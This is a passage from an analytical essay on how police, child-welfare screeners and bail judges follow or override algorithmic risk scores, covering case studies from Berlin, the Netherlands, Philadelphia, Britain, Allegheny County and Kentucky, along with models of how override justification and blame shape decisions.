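Lorenz's master's thesis, *The algocracy* (2019), had already generalised from Berlin to propose a new ideal type in Weber's sense, an organisation that coordinates its work mainly through automated advice. *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations* (Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan, 2021) compares it with three older types. A machine bureaucracy standardises work through detailed procedures, and an "infocracy" improves such a bureaucracy with information technology. A professional bureaucracy, such as a hospital, trains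 its staff for years and then relies on their judgement. The algocracy automates the professional bureaucracy, with algorithmic advice replacing training as the means of coordinating work.

A police planner who decides where to send officers against burglars makes an uncertain judgement that superiors cannot easily check. When a central office gives every map square a risk score, superiors can compare the planner's decision with it. Non-routine work becomes more standard, and control can move up the hierarchy. Lorenz found that the Berlin police ran KrimPro centrally and promoted its use through rewards and hierarchical mechanisms. He concluded that an algocracy achieves more control and obedience than an organisation that relies on training.

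The comparison with a planner's unaided judgement explains why a score is useful to a superior even if it is not very accurate. However, the Berlin case is weak evidence about algorithms in general. Lorenz used it to refine the ideal type and then to illustrate it, so it could hardly have contradicted the result. He also took part in all three studies of KrimPro, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Rewards and rank might have produced the same obedience to a list of streets that an experienced burglary detective had drawn up by hand.

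### A colleague's list

In the Dutch police, a colleague's list eventually replaced the forecast. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month ethnography of CAS, the forecasting system, and the intelligence officers whose task was to translate its predictions for police management. At first these officers passed the predictions on as messengers. Later they became interpreters, and finally curators who substituted their own judgement for the system's output.

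Intelligence officers were originally called information officers. They looked up facts in police databases on request, and colleagues saw the job as a place for police who were no longer fit for street work. The data scientist who built CAS doubted that patrol officers would study its maps, so the force gave the information officers their new title and asked them to add context. This was harder than expected because the maps sometimes marked entire districts as hotspots, or predicted thefts from cars in areas closed to cars, and the officers could not see which variables had produced a result. *Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022), a study of an English force, explains that the Dutch intelligence officers largely abandoned the predictions because police managers expected to hear why an area needed attention.

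Even while the intelligence officers still used CAS, they chose among its predictions by their own criteria. In November 2017, one of them had to choose among four burglary hotspots, two that turned up regularly and two that had never appeared before. She and a colleague picked the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the same places and take the forecasts less seriously. That may have been sensible management, but it was not based on where burglary was most likely. An officer who saw the two hotspots on a slide at the briefing would not have known why they were chosen.

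Intelligence officers were meant to provide back-office support and had no command over patrols, but they gained influence through people who did. By the end of the first year of fieldwork, an intelligence officer met the shift commander every morning before the briefing to say which crimes, places and times to emphasise. The to-do lists that guided patrol work had once been written by neighbourhood officers, but police management gradually took over the task, with the intelligence officers as its main source. Patrols then received the intelligence officers' selections as the commander's priorities or as items on a task list.

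Before a briefing in June 2018, CAS had predicted a high level of nuisance, and an intelligence officer had searched the databases for a matching suspect and added him to the slide by hand. Several patrol officers who knew the man said he was a much more serious offender and that it was ridiculous to watch him for mere nuisance. The commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there was bound to be a reasonable link.

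The commander vouched for the department without claiming to know that the suspect fitted the prediction. He had no evidence of his own, but his rank settled the argument. The intelligence officer who could have explained the choice took no recorded part in the exchange. Weber allowed an official to object before obeying, but an objection achieves little if the superior is passing on someone else's judgement and cannot explain its basis.

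Patrol officers had reasons besides rank for accepting the advice. Some thought decisions based on data were better than their own impressions, or that they lacked the knowledge to challenge such a complex system. One said he felt useless just driving around and liked having a place to go where a burglary was likely. Some of these officers may have agreed with the advice rather than deferred to it. The officers who objected to the nuisance suspect are more likely to have deferred, although what they did after the briefing is unknown.

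The Dutch findings also qualify the picture of CAS as a colleague. Analysts were largely free to use, alter or drop its predictions, but patrol officers received the outcome as a task. Fest et al. (2023) describe a similar shift in policing, in which discretion passes from officials who meet citizens to the data professionals who design and run information systems. If patrols visit 95% of the places on the slide, that rate measures how often they follow the intelligence officers rather than the algorithm.

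### Philadelphia's squares

Patrol officers in Philadelphia were far less impressed. The experiment there had two phases. From June to August 2015, the HunchLab program forecast burglary and vehicle crime for the day shift. From November 2015 to January 2016, it forecast shootings, robberies, serious assaults and homicides for the evening. In each phase, the researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. Officers in the first group received no forecasts, and those in the second were only told the forecasts. Officers in the other two groups were told the forecasts and their districts also got a marked car in one group and an unmarked car in the other.

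For every shift, HunchLab picked three squares per district, each 500 feet (about 150 metres) across. Quiet districts got as many squares as violent ones, so the selection did not show the overall level of risk. HunchLab also added a slight random component so that the same squares would not come up every day. A crew that thought a square made no sense might therefore have been right, but had no way to find out.

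Eight researchers spent just over 100 shifts in the dedicated cars. Ratcliffe and colleagues report that many officers objected to the squares because of what they knew about the area. Two officers complained that the program had sent them to roughly the same place three nights in a row and there had been no violence. They also said a homicide had recently happened one block outside a square. They expected retaliation nearby and thought the squares should have moved there. Others doubted that any computer could predict crime. Several wanted the researchers to ask street officers where the squares should go.

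Some of their objections were about staffing rather than accuracy. The department had received no extra cars for the experiment, so each car in a square was one fewer for emergency calls. Officers felt that they were leaving colleagues to do their share of the work, and perhaps to face danger without backup. One crew grew angrier with every call it could not attend. Crews were free to back up other officers who asked for help, but many did not understand this early on. An officer with ten jobs waiting made it sarcastically clear that he would not patrol the square. A supervisor struggling to find a car for the squares said that senior officers had promised vehicles and overtime but had provided neither.

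Some officers took a different view. One discovered streets she had never patrolled, despite having worked in her district for years. Others found time to talk to residents and gather information, partly because so little happened in the squares. Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no case in which a crew came upon a predicted crime in progress, as one would expect with such small areas and short periods. The experiment's results were slightly more favourable than the officers' opinions, with some positive results for marked cars, but only in the property-crime phase.

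The ride-alongs show more clearly that officers disagreed with the forecasts than that they disobeyed them. Crews who complained about an assigned square often stayed in it anyway. They treated the assignment as an order, so their adherence shows obedience to a supervisor rather than trust in HunchLab. The presence of a researcher in the car may also have kept some of them there. The main limit on command was the supply of cars, because a supervisor without a spare one could not carry out the plan. Whether Philadelphia's police used such forecasts in 2026 is unconfirmed.

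### Token use in Britain

British officers described more open ways of avoiding the forecasts. For *The 'uberization of policing'?*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 members of four major UK police organisations in 2017 and 2019. The title comes from a chief inspector who was helping to develop a forecasting app. He imagined that officers would receive a task on their phones, accept it with a tap and follow directions to a hotspot, much as Uber drivers do when they pick up passengers.

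The chief inspector and a software developer expected resistance and planned to overcome it by turning compliance into a game. An officer might score a point for reaching a hotspot and another for completing a task there, such as visiting a shop with a history of robberies. The force would publish the scores, and superiors would praise the officers with the highest ones. The chief inspector thought this would draw officers away from the fast main roads they preferred and into side streets.

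Many officers who had used predictive tools were unconvinced, saying the forecasts only repeated what they already knew, such as that thefts from shops would happen in shopping centres. They also knew that the forecasts depended on officers' own records, and that extra patrols in an area would produce more records there. As one put it, "hotspots get hotter". The most sceptical said they would switch the tools off. Others planned to turn them on but rarely follow the guidance, so the system would be recorded as used even though it had little influence on where they went.

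Dutch emergency-response officers had already found a similar way around a log. They knew that taking a call could mean hours of paperwork, so they sometimes set their radios to "unavailable" while they were driving around and free to respond. An electronic record restricts officers' behaviour only as far as it captures what their supervisor cares about, and officers quickly learn which button changes the record.

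In Britain, senior ranks as well as lower ones were sceptical. The head of a digital policing unit said he could not imagine officers blindly following a machine's suggestions. This matters when comparing Britain with Berlin, because an officer who ignores a forecast takes little risk if the boss doubts it too. Kent Police, whose trial of the forecasting program PredPol was one of the best known in Britain, did not renew its licence.

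These interviews are better evidence of attitudes than of conduct. Senior staff helped recruit the participants, many of whom worked on data, policy or software rather than on patrol. Some of the resistance was only what officers said they would do. The scoring game was still a plan, so nobody knows how officers would have behaved once their names appeared in the table.

Marciniak's interviews in an English police force show how senior officers can give a risk score weight without ordering anyone to follow it. In 2018, he interviewed seven officers who used automated risk scores for people with criminal records. The force had introduced the scores in 2016, and their use in 2026 is unconfirmed. The officers examined the scores critically and weighed them against other priorities, and the scores did not feed directly into oversight of their work. But senior officers who knew less about the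 cases used the scores as a reference point in meetings about resources, and staff feared having to answer for ignoring a score if something later went wrong. The seven came from a list of early and frequent users, so their colleagues may have paid less attention to the scores.

### Supervision, logging or local culture

Logging by itself is the weakest of the three explanations. The PRECOBS pilot recorded vehicle movements without identifying individual officers, and the British officers expected to meet the logging requirement by tapping a screen. Logging becomes more powerful when a supervisor uses it to question someone, as may have happened in Berlin, where the force monitored compliance. It would help to know how the force did this, and what happened if a unit ignored the map, before generalising from that case.

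Supervision fits more of the evidence, if the term includes setting priorities and assigning work as well as checking it. Berlin's local units felt pressure from above, Philadelphia's crews went to squares they thought pointless, and a Dutch commander ended a discussion that his officers were winning. In Britain, the chief inspector's scoring system was not in place, and some senior officers were sceptics themselves. But supervision needs resources. Philadelphia's sergeants had too few cars, and emergency calls competed with the forecast for those they had. *The Organization in the Loop* (2024) argues that in German predictive policing, conflicting goals and the division of a force into specialised units can hinder an algorithmic system as well as support it.

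Culture seems to explain whether officers believe a forecast better than it explains whether they act on it. Officers in Philadelphia and Britain valued their knowledge of the street and resented a tool that seemed to replace it, while some Dutch patrol officers thought their own knowledge was subjective. But Sandhu and Fussey found no significant differences between the four British forces, which suggests an outlook that police officers share rather than a local culture. Culture also can't explain why officers obey if their obedience is the only evidence of an obedient culture.

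The Philadelphia experiment came close to separating these explanations. Within one police department, using the same software, the awareness districts received forecasts as advice and the districts with dedicated cars received them as assignments. But the researchers rode only in the dedicated cars, so they did not observe what officers did when they were free to ignore the squares. A force could fill this gap by giving all its patrols the same forecasts and having sergeants in randomly chosen districts ask afterwards about every square a patrol missed.

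## The duty to justify an override

If sergeants asked only about the squares a patrol had missed, officers would have to explain why they skipped a square but not why they patrolled one. Some agencies build the same imbalance into their software. The duty officer in the opening example could accept "low risk" with one click but had to type a reason to raise the level. This requirement leaves her free to disagree but makes disagreeing more work, and at two in the morning she may accept the rating to avoid the extra work.

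### Forms of the duty

The child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, combines several forms of the duty. Its staff decide which reports of suspected neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. Allegheny County's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that investigation is the default for the highest scores, and that a supervisor who wants to drop such a case must override the default and justify this in writing.

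The hotline also has a form of sign-off. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the call screener, who takes the call and gathers the records, only recommends a course of action, and the supervisor decides. A screener who thinks a high score is wrong therefore has to persuade the supervisor. The county also documents and reviews overrides of the default for its highest scores, according to its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). In Spain's VioGén system, officers can override the risk level only by raising it.

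These rules burden officials in different ways. A written reason takes a few minutes and creates a record that someone may quote later. Sign-off requires a conversation with a person who may refuse. A one-way rule prohibits overrides in one direction. Defaults matter even when officials have no opinion, because the system's proposal stands unless someone changes it. If managers watch override rates, each override also makes the next one harder. An official who has overridden the system five times this month may accept its advice in a sixth case, even if the grounds for overriding it are the strongest of the six.

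### What the override log leaves out

Having to justify an override can hide much of an official's disagreement. Suppose an official who disagrees with the advice expects some benefit *b* from overriding it, such as harm avoided, and that justifying the override is a burden of size *k* in time and discomfort. She overrides only if *b* is greater than *k*. If *b* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across her disagreements and *k* is 0.6, she overrides in the 40% where she expects the most benefit. In the other 60% she follows the advice, and the file shows the same click as if she had agreed.

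Suppose an official disagrees with the advice in 200 of 1,000 cases, but overrides it in only 80 and gives way in the other 120. Her manager sees an adherence rate of 92% and a short override log, and may conclude that the system was right in 920 cases, though she thinks it was right in 800. If overrides took more effort to justify, the log would be even shorter, but the system's scores would be no more accurate.

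| Cost of justifying (*k*) | Disagreements that leave no trace | Adherence rate | Expected benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 84% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 92% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 98% | 81% |

The share of benefit lost is *k*², which is smaller than *k* because officials give up the least valuable overrides first. A moderate burden may therefore do little harm. Some of the burden is unavoidable, since writing takes time that the official could use for another case. Suppose that 0.1 of the 0.6 is working time and the rest is reluctance to face a supervisor's questions. It then makes sense for her to drop the disagreements where *b* is below 0.1. But in half of all disagreements *b* lies between 0.1 and 0.6, and she gives way in those only to avoid the supervisor's questions.

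The model's main weakness is that it assumes the official's estimate of *b* is accurate. She may be confident because of something the caller said or because of a prejudice about the neighbourhood, and she will override just as readily in either case. If justifying an override is equally burdensome whatever the reason, officials will drop the overrides they are unsure about, which are not necessarily the bad ones. To deter bad overrides, somebody has to read the reasons, and a poor reason has to have worse consequences for the official than a good one.

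In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) treat advice as a default that officials can be penalised for leaving, for example because departures trigger audits. In their model, the official faces an extra penalty only if her departure turns out to be a mistake, whereas a duty to write reasons burdens her just as much when she is right. They conclude that officials will follow the advice too often and so waste what they alone know about a case. From this theoretical argument, they suggest that a system should issue a recommendation less often if rejecting it carries an especially heavy penalty, and should make no recommendation when it is unsure.

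### Allegheny's default

Allegheny's rules resemble this design because most scores there come without a recommendation. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse, so the default to investigate matters only for reports of neglect, truancy, parental drug use and similar problems, about four-fifths of the total. In the tool's first version, used until November 2018, the default applied when a child's score for the risk of removal from home within two years was above 18. The county called this a "mandatory screen-in", with quotation marks because supervisors could reject it.

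The second version also set a default for low scores. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) says that an investigation is the default if the highest score in a report is above 17 and the household includes a child under 16. If the highest score is below 11 and all the children are at least 12, the default is no investigation, and staff must override it to open one. The first rule covered 24% of reports and the second covered 4%. For the other 72%, staff saw the score on a coloured bar and had full discretion. In the default cases, they saw a label such as "High-Risk Protocol" instead of the score, so a supervisor arguing against a high-risk default seems to have known only that the score was above 17.

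Supervisors overrode the first version's default in nearly four cases out of ten, far more often than Spanish police overrode VioGén. They investigated 63% of the reports marked "mandatory" in the tool's first year and 61% from December 2016 to November 2018.

The deference formula used earlier gives a rough estimate of the default's influence. Staff investigated 47% of reports in the next band down, which had no default. If they would have investigated the top band at the same rate without the default, then it led them to investigate (0.61 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 26%, of the cases they would otherwise have dropped. The true figure is probably lower, because families in the top band have more worrying records and staff would have investigated more of them anyway. Allegheny County concluded that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence" with the model, and was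 considering a stronger approach.

Figures from before the tool was introduced also give no sign that the default led supervisors to open many extra investigations. In those years, staff investigated three in four of the children whom the model would have marked for investigation. This figure counts children rather than reports, and the county was then investigating a larger share of all reports, so a direct comparison is not possible.

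The county explained that staff overrode the model because many of the children were older and the allegations did not seem to them like abuse or neglect. The model rated these children as high-risk because of their families' long histories with child protection, and hospital data confirmed that they were at higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. Both the staff and the model may have been right, since a 15-year-old who misses school may be in real danger, but a neglect investigation may do little to help. The county began to consider how to direct such teenagers to other services. In some cases, staff may therefore have objected to the proposed response rather than to the prediction, and an override rate does not distinguish between the two.

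Staff could also avoid the duty by judging a report before it had a score. In late 2017, turnover, medical leave and a rise in calls left the hotline short-staffed, and screeners began sorting new reports into piles by how serious they sounded. Some reports in the "likely not serious" pile later turned out to have high scores, sometimes a week or two after the call. The county admitted it had been lucky to notice, and began monitoring each step.

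The default may have gained influence later. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared reports from 2015 and 2016, before the tool was in use, with reports from the year after a revision in October 2019, adjusting for differences between the cases. The overall chance of an investigation had risen by only two percentage points, but it had risen substantially for reports under the high-risk default and fallen in every other category, including the one labelled "high". This pattern suggests that the default mattered, because if supervisors had used the score only as information, investigations of reports just below the threshold would probably have increased too.

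Other explanations are possible. The hotline may have had to drop other reports to make room for the additional high-risk investigations. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes, and that the COVID-19 pandemic began during the later period. They used abuse reports as a comparison group for other outcomes but could not do so for the decision to investigate, because the county must investigate every abuse report.

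Allegheny County still used the tool in 2026. Its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as support for professional judgement and mentions neither a default nor an override. An earlier version of the page refers to a threshold for "mandatory" investigation. The county may have changed the rule or only the description, so it is unclear whether supervisors still had to justify overrides that year.

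### Kentucky's judges

By the usual account, Kentucky's 2011 bail reform set a presumption of release for defendants with lower risk scores and required judges to give reasons for departing from it. Judges often departed from it anyway. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, draws on research by Stevenson and others to report that judges in several American jurisdictions also frequently overrode release recommendations to detain defendants. It is unconfirmed how detailed the reasons in Kentucky had to be, or whether the requirement still applied in 2026. The detail matters because having to write only "flight risk" would do little to discourage a judge from departing from the presumption.

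Judges may override more freely because no superior assigns their work or questions them daily about their overrides, although an appeal court may examine some of their decisions. A police officer who gives "flight risk" as the reason for an override has to expect a sergeant to read it. If this explanation is right, a duty to justify overrides makes advice binding mainly in organisations where whoever reads the reasons can also affect the writer's career.

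Allegheny's figures suggest that independence is only part of the explanation. The supervisors there work in a hierarchy and the county reviews their overrides, yet they rejected the default in nearly four cases out of ten. Like judges, though, they make the final decision and don't need approval beforehand. Having to ask permission may discourage overrides more than having to explain them afterwards. The county could help test this by publishing how often screeners argued against a high score and how often their supervisors agreed.

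The two groups also departed from the advice in opposite directions. Kentucky's judges rejected release, which was riskier for them because the defendant might commit a crime. Allegheny's supervisors rejected an investigation, which exposed them to criticism if the child came to harm. Fear of penalties after a bad outcome could help explain the judges' overrides, but it makes the supervisors' more surprising. The supervisors may have accepted the risk because every report they dropped saved their colleagues an investigation.

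Advice can affect decisions even when officials often override it. McLaughlin and Spiess cite later work by Albright, which isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that they changed how judges weighed the risks. Judges who often detain people against recommendations might have detained even more people without them.

### The case for requiring reasons

The research on bail also supports requiring judges to justify overrides. Green reports that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing scores could widen racial disparities in detention. If judges have to explain each departure, a court administrator can compare their reasons for similar defendants and challenge judges who apply a stricter standard to one group. But somebody has to make that comparison. Kentucky required judges to give reasons,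 which evidently did not remove the disparity there, because Albright's research on the state is part of Green's evidence for it.

The results in Allegheny were more encouraging. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children shrank by 32% after the county introduced the tool, though the change was not statistically significant. A separate study using a different method found a statistically significant reduction of 46%. Both figures reflect the score, the defaults and other changes together, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from making supervisors justify overrides.

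There was also room for better decisions about children with very high scores. Before the tool existed, when staff dropped reports about such children, nine in ten were reported again within two years. A new report does not prove the earlier decision was wrong, because custody disputes can also produce repeated calls, as Vaithianathan and colleagues point out. But with a rate this high, it seems reasonable to ask supervisors for a sentence or two of explanation before they close a case.

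However, the county benefited from hearing its staff's doubts. The first version of the tool used two models, one predicting whether a child would be removed from home and the other whether somebody would report the child again. Staff found that reports with high scores on the second model often did not seem to need an investigation. A comparison with hospital records of children's injuries then suggested that the second model's scores added nothing to the first's, and the county dropped it. If staff had kept their doubts to themselves, the county might have used the model for longer. It has since added a way for staff to report a score that seems wrong, even if they do not override it.

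A written reason can also help the person affected, who can challenge it in an appeal or a complaint. But a duty that covers only overrides does not always help the people who need it most. In Kentucky, judges had to give a reason for rejecting the presumption of release, a decision that could keep the defendant in jail. In Allegheny, supervisors have to write a reason for not investigating a high-scoring family, but not for investigating one. An agency could require reasons for every decision that imposes a burden on someone, whatever the score, or require the same justification for following the algorithm's advice as for overriding it.

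Green would place the main duty on the agency. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed, and obtain public approval. In Allegheny, where supervisors must now defend each exception to the default, the leadership would have to defend the default itself.

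## Blame for errors made against the advice

An official can type a reason for an override in a few minutes, but may have to defend the override long afterwards if the case ends badly. Suppose the former partner in the opening example attacks the woman a week after her statement. The duty officer left the level at "low", so she can tell the inquiry that she filled in the form correctly and applied the measures for that level. Suppose instead that the system had returned "high", the rules had let officers lower a level, and she had lowered it to "low". The woman would have had the same protection and suffered the same attack, but the file would show that one officer, identified by name, had rejected a warning.

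An error made against the advice is harder to defend because critics can point to a decision already in the file that the officer should have made. To criticise her for leaving a "low" score unchanged, they would have to argue that a careful officer would have gone beyond it, which the superiors who told her to use the system may not want to do. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal over a low bail for a defendant who later committed a lethal crime. Critics complained, among other things, that the bail was inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment.

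Hindsight makes this worse. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people who evaluate a judge's reasoning are not supposed to consider how the case turned out, but they often know the outcome, and it may influence their evaluation. A superior has some reason to look more closely at a failed override, since a departure from good advice is more likely to be a mistake. But one attack is weak evidence of poor judgement. If one in 20 low-risk women is attacked again, an officer who correctly rates 100 women as low risk should still expect about five of them to be attacked again.

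### Errors that nobody sees

An official can also make the opposite mistake and act against a danger that did not exist. Suppose police closely monitor 100 men, each of whom would have a 10% chance of attacking if left alone. About 90 would have done nothing anyway, but nobody can tell which ones, and every month without an attack looks like a success. If the police leave the same men alone, about ten attacks follow, and each leaves a victim and a file that somebody may reopen.

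The same imbalance exists elsewhere. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a judge who jails a harmless defendant may face no scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. A manager who rejects a good applicant never sees the work the applicant would have done. People subjected to a needless action, such as a family under investigation, may be sure it was needless but can seldom prove it. Albright also cites a finding that judges decided more harshly after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The arrest gave them no information about the people in front of them, but it may have reminded them of the consequences of a visible mistake.

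### How penalties move the threshold

McLaughlin and Spiess's model shows how much such penalties can change decisions. Say that an official can either act, for instance by detaining a defendant or sending a patrol, or take no action. A needless action costs *c*₁ and a missed harm costs *c*₂. If she believes that harm will follow inaction with probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*₁ and inaction has an expected cost of *pc*₂. She should act when inaction is the more costly of the two, which is when

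*p* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

Now add blame. If the advice was to act, she took no action and harm followed, she pays an extra penalty *d*₂. If the advice was to take no action, she acted and the action was needless, she pays an extra penalty *d*₁. The victim is no worse off because of *d*₂, since only the official pays it. Her thresholds become

after "act" advice: *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*₂)

after "no action" advice: (*c*₁ + *d*₁) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*₁)

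Suppose *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 4, so a missed harm is four times as bad as a needless action. Let *d*₁ = 1 and *d*₂ = 5, because missed harms are more likely to come to light.

| Situation | Cost to her of a needless action | Cost to her of a missed harm | She acts if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Penalties, after "act" advice | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Penalties, after "no action" advice | 2 | 4 | 33% |

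These thresholds apply to her estimate of the risk after she has considered the advice, so the penalty affects her decision in addition to anything she has learned from the advice. Suppose an interview leaves her thinking the risk is 8%. The system then advises her to act, which she knows it does twice as often in cases that end in harm as in cases that do not. She sensibly doubles the odds from 8:92 to 16:92, a risk of about 15%. At 15% she should still take no action, because the expected loss is 0.60 (0.15 × 4) from inaction and 0.85 from acting. But the penalty raises her expected loss from inaction to 1.35 (0.15 × 9), so she acts.

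The agency loses 0.25 in this case, the difference between 0.85 and 0.60, and gets no benefit from the interview. The officer learned there that the case was less dangerous than the system's data could show, but she does what she would have done without that information. The same can happen after "no action" advice. If she puts the risk at 25%, she ought to act, because the expected loss is 0.75 if she acts and 1.00 if she doesn't. But the penalty raises her own expected loss from acting to 1.50, so she leaves the case alone.

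Officials who are sure of their view will override the advice despite the penalty for doing so wrongly, because they don't expect to be wrong. The penalty therefore does the most damage in uncertain cases, which is partly why McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding advice in some of them. They show that when officials fear penalties, advice can lead to worse decisions than no advice. This cannot happen if officials understand the advice correctly and have no penalty to fear.

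The argument that penalties waste information holds only if the official already weighs the two kinds of error correctly. An officer in a short-staffed unit may give a needless patrol a weight of 2 rather than 1, and would then send a patrol only when the risk exceeds 33%. A penalty of 4 for wrongly ignoring "act" advice would lower her threshold to the correct 20%. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that penalties may improve decisions here, though the officer would still make less use of what she alone knows.

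The thresholds can also move without any threat of blame. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they judge both against a reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the advice becomes that reference point, the official behaves as though she faced penalties. If losses count double, the thresholds in the example become 11% and 33%, almost the same as before. An official who would deeply regret ignoring a correct warning may therefore make the same decisions as one who fears her sergeant. To find out whether blame is responsible, researchers need to see whether decisions change when the amount of scrutiny does.

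### Kentucky's recommendations

Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state used one version of a checklist that gave each defendant 0 to 24 points for the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge and could report whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge decided in a few minutes. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The calculation of the points and levels stayed the same, so judges who had used the levels purely as information had no reason to decide differently.

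Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the control group. Among defendants at low or moderate risk, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%.

Part of this rise may have come from the risk levels, because the law also required judges to consider them and some had probably ignored them before. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The results implied that judges had used them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright still found that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30 to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, or by about 5 to 6 percentage points from a base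 of 16%. Albright also checked people arrested for minor offences who had no risk points. Any judge could see that they were low risk, but their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

By the deference formula used earlier, judges deferred to the recommendation in roughly 22% of the cases in which they would otherwise have demanded money (0.15 / 0.69), or somewhat fewer if the risk levels caused part of the rise. They still demanded money in more than half of the cases in which the recommendation was against it, so Kentucky's adherence rate was below 50%, compared with about 95% for VioGén. Yet the evidence that officials deferred is much stronger in Kentucky.

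Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a defendant commits a crime after being released, the judge can say that the state recommended the release. Albright quotes a report that judges in New York routinely told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

In this account, following the advice reduces an official's loss from an error, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, departing from it increases that loss. Both can have the same effect on the threshold. If "no action" advice reduces the official's loss for a missed harm from 4 to 2, she acts only when the probability of harm is above 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%, just as she did when she faced a penalty of 1 for needless action. The reduced-liability version fits the duty officer better. Nobody is likely to blame her for raising a level needlessly, but if she leaves it at "low"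 and the woman comes to harm, she can point to the score in her defence.

However, Albright inferred the role of liability, and nobody measured what the judges feared. The figures suggest that judges did not treat the recommendation only as information about the defendant. They are consistent with fear of blame, but also with judges thinking that the legislature wanted more releases and that they should respect its wishes. The effort of giving a reason probably explains less, since a judge could override the recommendation with a few words to the officer on the phone.

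The legislature also decided how many defendants the recommendation would cover. About 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but before the change judges had released only 32% of all defendants without money bail. To match that practice, the recommendation would have covered only defendants scoring below 4 points, but it covered everyone below 14. The risk predictions would have been the same with either cut-off. If Albright is right about liability, whoever chooses the cut-off also chooses which mistakes a judge can make with little risk of blame.

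Albright also cites research on mistakes officials made when calculating recommended sentences under American sentencing guidelines. When a mistake raised or lowered the recommendation, the actual sentence tended to move in the same direction, although the mistake contained no information about the crime. The judges presumably did not know about the mistakes, so they may have followed the recommendation because they trusted it rather than because they feared the consequences of ignoring it.

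Evidence on fear of blame itself comes from judges who face elections. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail decisions around competitive partisan elections, when the public watches judges more closely. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards. The extra adherence made little difference to how many defendants committed new offences or missed court.

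Judges learn nothing new about a defendant just because an election is near, so better information is an unlikely explanation for this change. But some judges may have wanted to look tough before the vote. They would then have detained more people whatever the advice was, and their adherence to "detain" advice would have risen as a result. A better test would be whether judges also follow release advice more closely before an election. If they do, they are probably using the advice to protect themselves from blame rather than trying to look tough.

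### Passing the blame to a machine

An official can use advice as protection only if other people accept it as an excuse. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this in a laboratory in *Hiding Behind Machines*. Participants had up to five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles. Each then chose whether to count their own results or an agent's. For some participants the agent was another person in the session, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. The chosen results determined how much money a third participant received, and that participant could raise or cut the pay of whoever had made the choice.

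After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to a machine were treated significantly more leniently than people who had delegated to a person, but after a good outcome the type of agent made no difference. The algorithm was as reliable as the human agents, so reliability cannot explain the leniency. Participants did not seem to expect it, though, and were about as likely to delegate to a machine as to a person.

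That matters for the theory because an official has no reason to follow advice for protection if she doesn't expect it to protect her. Staff in a real agency may learn to expect protection after watching a few inquiries, but the participants had no chance to do so. A more basic difference is that the participants handed the task over completely, whereas the duty officer receives advice and still makes the decision under her own name. The experiment compares blame for relying on a machine with blame for relying on a person, but no one in it rejected a machine's advice and turned out to be wrong.

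Other experiments come closer to her position, but their results are mixed. Feier and colleagues cite research by Shank and others in which people who monitored an AI received less blame for its wrongdoing than people who worked without one. They also cite a study by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people who shared a decision with a machine felt about as responsible and guilty as people who shared it with another person.

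### The nearest person takes the blame

Staff who follow the advice may still be blamed for errors. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, along with their media coverage, and found that responsibility may fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnographic research, explains in its description of a session with Elish that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

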